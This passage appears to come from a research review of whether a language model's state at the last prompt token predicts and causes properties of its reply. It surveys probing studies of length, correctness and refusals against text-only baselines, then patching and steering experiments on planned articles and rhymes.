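The best layer to probe also depends on the attribute. Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted length and the number of reasoning steps best from middle layers, and the animal or chosen option best from later ones. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct about equally well from all but the first few layers. Ashok and May found no general rule except that early layers predict poorly, so researchers have to test several layers for each task.

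Larger models' replies are generally easier to predict. Dong and colleagues compared sizes within four model families, for both reply length and the choice of animal, and found that probes did better on the larger models. Across families, though, a larger model could be harder to predict than a smaller one. Ashok and May also had more success as model size increased from 3 to 8 to 70 billion parameters. But when Merzouk and colleagues predicted reply length on GSM8K, their probe had 0.71 times the baseline's error on Qwen3-32B and 0.72 times on Llama 3.1 8B, so the model four times the size was hardly more predictable. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models of 2026.

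## Predicting whether the answer will be right, and what the prompt's text already gives away

Unlike a reply's length, its correctness depends on the facts as well as on what the model writes. Ashok and May had mixed results when they tried to predict correctness, as did Dong and colleagues, but other researchers have since reported much higher scores on trivia, maths and code. It is less clear how much of this success requires the model's states, because the text of a question often shows how hard the question is.

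### Factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions with short answers, using greedy decoding. For each model, they averaged the last prompt token's states over the questions it went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong. If these averages are μ₁ and μ₀, the probe is the direction w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new state h gets the score

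score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. A positive score means that the state lies on the side of the correct answers.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and then tested them on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a text-only baseline on the same questions. It used a vector for each question from a separate OpenAI model and had no access to the tested model's states. The table gives the range of scores across the six models:

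| Test questions | Probe | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text-only baseline did better than the probe for five of the six models. But the baseline transferred poorly, and the probe nearly always did better on the next four sets of questions. The probe also usually did better than the model's own stated confidence, although on simple sums Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.91, against 0.84 for the probe.

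Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the states contain a signal about the model's own competence that is missing from the question's meaning. The comparison only partly supports this. These states transferred better than one kind of text vector, but another language model's states might have transferred just as well.

No method did much better than chance on GSM8K, where the answer takes several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K itself, however, did reasonably well, so the states contain relevant information, but along a different direction. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, and the researchers suggest that some of these directions track cues specific to a dataset.

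Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", and the questions they answered this way tended to have the lowest scores. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The direction may therefore measure something like confidence, or how well known the subject of the question is.

### Maths, code and long reasoning

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths and programming problems. They chose the best layer for each model and the best position among the chat-format tokens at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, a linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.84 across three sets of maths problems. A baseline that used the prompt's words, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 0.64, and prompt length alone scored 0.61.

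*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap for programming. The last prompt token's state predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

These predictions become less accurate when a model reasons at length before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. They drew five replies to each problem and took the most common answer:

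| Effort | Correct answers | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words of the prompt | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

At high effort, the linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76. The researchers suggest that the information is still there but is no longer arranged along a single direction. Other results fit this explanation less well. At medium effort, the network did worse than the linear probe. When the two models predicted the share of replies that would be correct, instead of the majority answer, the network's rank correlation at high effort was 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe.

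The high-effort scores are also based on few failures. They are averages over three datasets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model got 28 of those right at high effort. If each dataset counts equally, a third of the score depends on two wrong answers.

We would expect some decline anyway, because a long chain of reasoning contains many random choices and chances to correct a mistake. The text-only baselines fell too, which suggests that the remaining failures were harder to predict from the prompt by any method.

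### Sending hard questions to stronger models

A company that runs several models can use such probes to decide which one should answer each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and effort level. For each prompt, they chose the option i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted chance of success, cᵢ is the usual cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.2, an expensive one costs 1, and λ is 0.1. On an easy question, with predicted chances of 0.90 and 0.95, the cheap model wins by 0.88 to 0.85. If its chance drops to 0.40 on a harder question while the expensive model's is 0.90, the expensive one wins by 0.80 to 0.38.

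They applied this rule to two models with 7 billion parameters and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B. On the competition problems in MATH, it matched the 92 per cent accuracy of the strongest option at about 70 per cent lower cost. It also matched the strongest option on AIME 2025, for a little over a third less. On GSM8K, where nearly all the options did well, the rule selected one of the small models, which was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about a seventh of the cost. The rule's costs cover only the models' output, although each model has to process the prompt before its probe can make a prediction.

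A router can save money even if its probes only detect hard questions. Why a probe works matters more if we want to use it on new kinds of questions or draw conclusions about the model.

### How much the type of prompt explains

The main objection to these results is that a probe may only detect how hard the prompt is, or what kind it is. The last prompt token's state reflects the whole prompt, so it surely contains such information. A probe could then predict the outcome without using anything about how this particular model will approach the task.

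Reply length gives a simple example. Suppose half the prompts ask for a story and get replies averaging 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. The other half ask for a fact and get replies averaging 10 tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. The overall mean is 155, and each group's mean is 145 away from it. The variance splits into two parts:

between the types: 145² = 21,025

within the types: (50² + 3²) / 2 = 1,254.5

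The type of prompt accounts for 21,025 / 22,279.5, or about 94 per cent, of the variance. A probe that only distinguishes stories from facts therefore reaches an R² of 0.94, although it cannot tell a long story from a short one. A probe that also explained half of the variation within each type would be much better, but it would score only 0.97 on the same mixed set of prompts.

The difficulty of a question can also predict whether the answer will be right. If a model gets 80 per cent of easy questions right and 20 per cent of hard ones, and both are equally common, knowing only whether a question is easy or hard gives an AUROC of 0.80. That is about as high as many reported probe scores.

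Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways the question alone can help predict whether a model will answer correctly in real datasets. A model may be better at science than at history, so the subject predicts the outcome. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess correctly. Some datasets also accept only one of several correct answers, which makes certain kinds of question look harder than they are.

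To measure the effect, they predicted Llama 3 8B's correctness from vectors produced by a 22.7-million-parameter text encoder. Such a small model can represent a question's subject and form but holds few facts. Predictions from its vectors still scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. The 0.83 was on ParaRel, where a probe on Llama's own states scored 0.89.

Seo and colleagues then split ParaRel so that the test questions were about subjects missing from the training data. The encoder's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. This suggests that much of the original score came from recognising subjects, but the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. They treat this lead as the part of the probe's score that comes from the model itself, which assumes that the small encoder captures everything relevant about the question. On a dataset that requires longer explanations, the same change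 shrank the lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

### Stricter baselines

By 2026, more researchers were reporting text-only baselines, and the probes did not always outperform them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's success on programming problems was slightly easier to predict from the prompt's words (0.83) than from the model's states (0.81). For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, prompt length was a better predictor on maths (0.73) than the linear probe (0.68). The researchers who predicted code correctness also removed from the states whatever prompt length could predict linearly, but length is only one sign of difficulty.

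*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a September 2026 audit by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, gives stronger evidence for the objection. They asked models to write the conclusions that follow from sets of logical premises. Before the answer began, a baseline using four simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe on the models' states under transfer. They argue that a high score in this kind of experiment can't show that the states contain more than such measures capture, though they don't rule out that the states do.

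The way researchers grade answers can also make a predictor look better than it is. When researchers marked a conclusion as correct because it contained the right keywords, the grade depended partly on the conclusion's length and form, which are easy to predict. Some predictors that had looked good did worse once two independent language models judged the answers instead.

In November 2026, Kazei, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, proposed a rule for such experiments. Only the accuracy a probe gains over the best text-only baseline should count as evidence about the model's internal state:

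margin = probe's accuracy − strongest baseline's accuracy

Kazei used four baselines. The first used the question's words and the second used numerical features of the text. The other two added the question's subject and a label for how hard an annotator expected the question to be. The test set had 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. The last group matters because a question that mentions 2025 is easy to recognise and hard for an older model to answer.

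By this standard, the states of Qwen3-1.7B added little. The margin for predicting correct answers was 2.4 percentage points over all questions and −2.5 points among the obscure facts, both within the normal variation between test runs. The standard also slightly favours the probe, which uses the best of 29 layers.

Probes for whether a model can tell that it is being tested have a related problem. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a direction with no information about testing could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores.

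### Where probes do better than the text

Under the same rule, the states of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness on PopQA, a set of factual questions, 24.9 points better than Kazei's best baseline. The margin for Qwen3-1.7B was 4.4 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8. Most of Llama's advantage remained after Kazei left out the questions Llama refused to answer. One possible cause is that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly.

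This large margin is convincing only if the baselines are strong. Word counts from 800 questions don't show whether a person is famous, but a language model's states probably do, and models are more often correct about famous people. But this wouldn't explain why the margin was so much smaller for Qwen.

Refusals were easier to predict than correct answers. Probes separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 points better than the baselines on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points better on Gemma 2 2B. This makes sense because the model itself determines whether it refuses, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded most strongly to versions of the word "as", so at least part of the probe's success comes from predicting the first reply token.

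Villuri and colleagues also built a task on which probes clearly beat text-only methods. Qwen3-0.6B was asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times. Its answer was therefore right only when the conclusion was valid, which was half the time. A probe on the model's states at the answer had an AUROC of 0.96 on proof structures missing from the probe's training data. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave 0.76, and a general text encoder gave 0.64. Probes on the last prompt token of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions reached 0.99.

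Some false conclusions are easy to spot because they sound implausible, so the researchers looked at pairs that contained the same words with the roles swapped. On these, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. It therefore depended on whether the conclusion followed from the premises, which rules out simple cues in the wording. However, a probe on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, scored 0.99 on the same questions. The states contain the result of a computation on the prompt, but other models can do that computation too.

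Lugoloobi and colleagues answer the objection differently. They used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on how students had done on them. Probes predicted these ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Yet probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, and difficulty for people and difficulty for the model diverged as reasoning effort increased. So the probes detect more than what people find hard, though they may be detecting what language models in general find hard.

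### Comparing different models on the same prompts

The prompt determines the state at its last token, so that state may reflect only features that any capable model would represent, rather than how this particular model handles the prompt. Researchers can test this by giving the same prompt to different models.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B would each answer a question correctly. Each probe used either the model's own state at the end of the question or another model's state. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's states were often the best for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly.

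One reason could be that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the maths problems, so any sign that Gemma will succeed also helps to predict Llama's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

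On these questions, a model's own states predicted whether its answer would be right better than other models' states did, for all three factual datasets. The advantage was small, usually 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC when averaged over layers, and up to 0.08 at the best layer. It appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way up the network and grew in later layers, as we would expect if it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact. In maths there was no advantage, and on one dataset the other models' states predicted better.

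The factual advantage may be somewhat inflated. If a probe on Gemma's states uses signs that Gemma will succeed, those signs lead to wrong predictions on exactly the questions where Gemma and Llama differ. But this can happen only if the states contain information specific to each model, so the result is still evidence that they do.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison for models' predictions about themselves. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as the other learned to predict its own.

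### Repeated samples from the same prompt

Random sampling can produce both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Both answers then face the same difficulty, so difficulty can't explain why a probe ranks one above the other. But the state at the last prompt token is also the same, so any probe on it gives both replies the same score and can at best predict how often the model will answer the question correctly. Comparing replies to the same question can therefore only test probes on states after the reply has begun.

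*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its layers four times. The questions were logic puzzles, and the probe used states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. On one set of 1,164 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683. A baseline that combined the model's confidence in its tokens with simple facts about the question, such as the depth of the proof, did almost as well, at 0.681. Adding the last prompt token's state to this baseline raised its AUROC only to 0.709.

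When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. The question's difficulty can't explain this difference, so the early reasoning must contain other signs of whether the answer will be right.

Much of that information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of the pairs correctly. The probe did well mainly on pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner, which suggests that it partly detected replies that were reaching a conclusion too quickly. On GSM8K, it ranked 53 per cent of pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance.

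## Whether the last prompt token's state causes the later text

Even if a probe beats every text-only baseline, the later text may not depend on the state the probe uses. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the state at the last prompt token and see whether the reply changes to match. The length steering by Merzouk and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they changed the states at every position. Other researchers have changed the state at a single token, and their results vary widely by task and model.

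### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. They imagine one model that always writes the same token and another that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many tokens ahead in both cases, although neither task requires planning.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it somewhere beyond the next token. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits. They call it planning only if both conditions hold.

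One example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would be the obvious next word whatever the capital was.

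If the state at the last prompt token meets the first condition, some later text depends on it. The second condition is about the words between that token and the later text.

### Replacing the state in the animal task

Dong and colleagues used the last prompt token's state to predict which animal a model would add to a story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with Llama 3 8B and the Qwen3 models. They gave each model the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the prompts that led to the four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more. The probe they used to predict the animal had an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama 3 8B at every layer but the first. The score was about 0.6 for Qwen3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

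They then paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal. While the model replied to the first prompt, they replaced the states at that prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from the second prompt. The first reply token therefore came from the second prompt, as did the keys and values that later tokens read from the replaced position. If those states determined the animal, the reply should contain the second prompt's animal.

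This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model they tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30 per cent. Some of the matches may be luck. If the patch merely disturbed the reply, and the new animal was equally likely to be any of the other three, a third of the changes would match by chance.

Llama 3 8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also studied, responded to the patch more often than the Qwen3 models did. Hanna and Ameisen also caution that several features may jointly determine the animal, in which case researchers would have to change all of them. The patch replaced the whole state at the last prompt token, so any features it missed must be at other tokens, such as those in the story's first sentence.

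Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models plan in this task at all. One reply introduced "a small, curious fox", and the words before "fox" would suit many other animals. This is evidence only against backward planning, because a model could choose the fox early and still describe it in general terms.

### States that carry a task into another prompt

Some earlier experiments found much larger effects at the last prompt token. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right continuation is "Yellow". They took a middle layer's state at the last arrow and patched it into a prompt that contained only "Corn →". To make sure that this state carried the task and not the answer, they computed it with "Plum" in place of "Corn".

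The experiment covered 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities. The patched models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

The patch could override examples that were still in the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet, while the patched state, or *task vector*, came from examples of capitalisation. The model capitalised the letter in 77 per cent of cases. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the patched task in 78 and 95 per cent of cases.

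These effects are so much larger than in the animal task partly because every answer is a single token, which the model computes from the state at the last arrow. Patching that state therefore affects the answer directly. It is more surprising that a middle-layer state can represent a task separately from the word the model applies it to. The experiment doesn't show whether the state would still matter several tokens into a reply.

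Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector for each task from the attention heads that carry information about it. For GPT-J, they averaged each of ten heads' outputs at the last token over many prompts with the same task, then summed the averages. Adding this *function vector* at the last token of a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

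They also tried the antonym vector in ordinary sentences. After a prompt such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent without the vector. They added the vector at the last prompt token and again at every new token, so the result doesn't show how long the effect would last if they added it only at the last prompt token.

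Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for where such states occur in a prompt. In Gemma 3 models, a linear probe could identify the task from states throughout the prompt, but only the states at certain tokens, especially the colon just before the answer, could make the model do the task when transferred to a prompt without examples.

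Two counting tasks hardly transferred even from the colon. With 32 examples in the original prompt, the patched state restored less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not condense such tasks into the state at one token, because the tasks require tracking several items. They also found more distributed representations in tasks that chain several subtasks.

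### Choosing between "a" and "an"

In some tasks, the next word depends on a later one. Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" requires information about at least how the noun begins. The model computes the article from the last prompt token's state, so that state must contain this information.

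The two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

To find out how, Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that imitate each MLP with many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. At the last prompt token, "is", they found features that represent the planned noun. Setting these to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activity by five greatly improved its choice, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. None of this had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because models choose the more common article by default.

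The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" only because the vectors they write happen to align with the unembedding vector for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features again while holding all others fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, such as ones that promote a particular article.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That explanation is less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which continues with "is 1", and Hanna and Ameisen found similar features for that prompt. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", few such features were active, and changing them had little effect.

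Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found in *What's the plan?* that a planned noun also affects the article before it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered at one token near the end of each question, using the average difference in activations between questions that suggest one noun, such as "eye", and questions that suggest another, such as "heart". In every model, this made the target noun more common in the answers and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" to match.

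But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other noun succeeded much less often than asking a question about that noun. Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is probably spread across several positions and layers. Their prompts ended in "Answer:", so all the tokens they steered came before the last prompt token. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question.

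They also asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When they wrote "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never continued with "1". So the steering must have affected the number through more than the verb, at least in this example.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

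Rhyming couplets test whether the last prompt token's state affects text further ahead, because the rhyming word comes at the end of the next line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes them. One prompt ended with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and a line break, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

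Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, the last prompt token. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Changing the features at other tokens had no effect in this example.

The researchers also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, and often rewrote the rest of the line to fit. For example, when they injected "green" after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote about a meadow. So a change at the last prompt token affected both a word many tokens later and the words leading up to it, which satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

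The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or their method may have missed some features. The model's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment.

### Rhymes in open models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 open models use the line break in this way. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

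The first experiment used ordinary text as a control. The models continued passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and linear probes used each state to predict the tokens that followed it. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was.

The models then completed 1,200 couplets. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than they had predicted the eighth token of ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break also predicted the rhyming word better than probes on the first tokens of the second line, which are closer to it. In Gemma 3, the line break's lead over the first token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

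This alone does not show that the models plan their rhymes at the line break. Ma and Rui point out that attention may have copied information about the first line's last word to the line break without any later token using it, so they used activation patching.

They paired prompts that called for different rhymes, such as one whose first line ended in "fright" and one whose first line ended in "fear". Both prompts also contained the opening of the second line, "and hoped that", so the patch could not work by changing how the line began. In one run, they replaced the states at the first line's last word with those from the other prompt. In another, they replaced the states at the line break. They then counted how often the model's rhyme matched the other prompt. With states replaced at all layers, the rates for the largest models and Gemma 3 12B were:

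| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not in the table, replacing the state at the line break succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time. Only Gemma 3 27B relied on that state, although probes could find the rhyme there in other models too. Gemma's two rates can add up to more than 100 per cent because they come from separate runs. Replacing the last word's states also changes what the line break receives through attention.

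In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the last word's state at a single early layer changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this largely stopped working, and replacing the line break's state began to work. Replacing the line break's state was most successful at layer 33, where it worked 63 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78 per cent. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

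In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the line break's state had almost no effect at any layer. These models kept getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen describe how this works in the larger Qwen3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and carry the rhyme information forward from there. A model that does this can write most of the second line before it retrieves the rhyme.

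### Five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that move the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Replacing one head's output at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. The top three gave that word at least 95 per cent of their attention.

Replacing the outputs of these three heads together still had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five produced the other prompt's rhyme in 46 per cent of replies. This may be because the heads carry overlapping information, so the unchanged ones can preserve the original rhyme until researchers replace enough of the others.

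The heads' outputs at the line break might also differ between the two prompts for reasons unrelated to the last word. Ma and Rui used path patching to exclude this, in two steps:

1. They ran the original prompt, replaced only the state at the last word, and recorded what the selected heads wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the original prompt again with the last word unchanged, and inserted only the recorded outputs.

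Any effect in the second run must have passed from the last word through these heads to the line break, and from there to the reply. With the five heads, the other prompt's rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of replies. That is 90 per cent of the rate from replacing the whole state at the best layer, though the estimate is rough with so few prompts. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of MLPs at the line break. Including fifteen heads lowered the rate to 32 per cent, so the effect did not come just from changing more of the network.

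### Whether the rhyme shapes the rest of the line

Maar and colleagues also steered rhymes, using average differences between first lines that end in different sounds. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Gemma 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by removing the last word of each couplet's second line and having the model complete that line again without seeing the first. For example, the model might again end "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick". The original rhyme returned more often than chance in every model, so the words before it must have led towards it.

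A shared topic could explain part of that result, since a first line about a bird may lead to a second line about singing even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes the target rhyme while the first line stays the same. After steering, the second lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had led to the original one.

In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of this effect. Steering at the line break, for example, made the model more likely to continue "And stood for years, enduring" with "sun and rain" than with "every trick". Maar and colleagues measured this as the difference between the logits of the two continuations' first tokens, which was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. When they gave only the two heads their steered outputs and left the model otherwise unsteered, the difference was 4.61. The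 heads therefore recovered (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89 per cent, of the change. In three other couplets, the heads recovered between 59 and 93 per cent.

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of backward planning in Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, while the largest normally rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The middle of the second line changed as well. To test whether these changes helped produce the new rhyme, they gave the model each version of the second line without its last word and steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with either version.

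The two tests' results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. This could hide a small advantage from the altered middle. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so only the words in the middle of the line could suggest the rhyme. Their test is probably more sensitive, but it doesn't show how strongly a plan affects each word.

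Controlling an exact word was harder than controlling a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues steered between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. These models may therefore represent the sound of the rhyme at the line break more clearly than the particular word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, researchers could inject a specific word even if it didn't rhyme.

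### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of intervention. If the same information is available at two tokens, removing one copy, replacing it and steering it can give three different results. Suppose a head in the second line collects a rhyme signal equally from the last word and the line break. A signal of +1 favours words like "night", and −1 favours words like "rain":

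| Change at the line break | Signal the head collects | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | night |
| Block attention to it | 1 × 1 = 1 | night |
| Replace its signal with −1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 | undecided |
| Steer by adding −4 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 | rain |

The line break and another token each supply half of the signal for the rhyme, so both blocking attention and steering give misleading results. Blocking attention suggests that the line break doesn't matter, while steering suggests that it determines the rhyme.

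The results for Gemma 3 27B follow the same order. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of replies by replacing the line break's state at the best layer, and in 85 to 95 per cent by steering at layers 30 to 40. They used different prompts for the two tests, so the rates are not exactly comparable.

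Ma and Rui acknowledge that a patched state might influence the reply even if the model doesn't normally use the information there. The change around layer 30 makes this less likely for Gemma 3 27B. After that layer, the model usually kept its original rhyme even when they replaced the last word's state, so the later layers must have been getting the rhyme from somewhere else, probably the line break.

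Redundant copies are a weaker explanation for the results from Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Strong steering should override a second copy, but steering at the line break had no clear effect in either model, so they seem not to use the rhyme information there at all. In the animal task, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the last prompt token's states but did not steer them, so that result could mean either that other tokens contain the same information or that the model chooses the animal later.

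The kind of attribute matters too. The last prompt token's state only has to contain information that determines the first reply token, such as the task in a one-word answer or the noun that decides between "a" and "an". It doesn't have to contain a rhyme or an animal that comes later, and the model can easily look up a rhyme from the last word of the first line. A model might be more likely to store an answer that takes many layers to compute, although the rhyme experiments can't test this.

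Larger models generally show more signs of planning, but size alone doesn't determine whether they use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it even though Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost eight times as many parameters, does not. The models' design or training could explain this, but Ma and Rui don't establish the cause.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own replies may encourage planning. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have chosen "a", so the model doesn't have to deal with the results of poor planning. Reinforcement learning removes this help. Comparisons of chat and base models have given mixed results so far. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of rhyme planning after chat training. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests of Qwen3, the chat versions were better at choosing between "is" and "are",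 but the base versions were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an".
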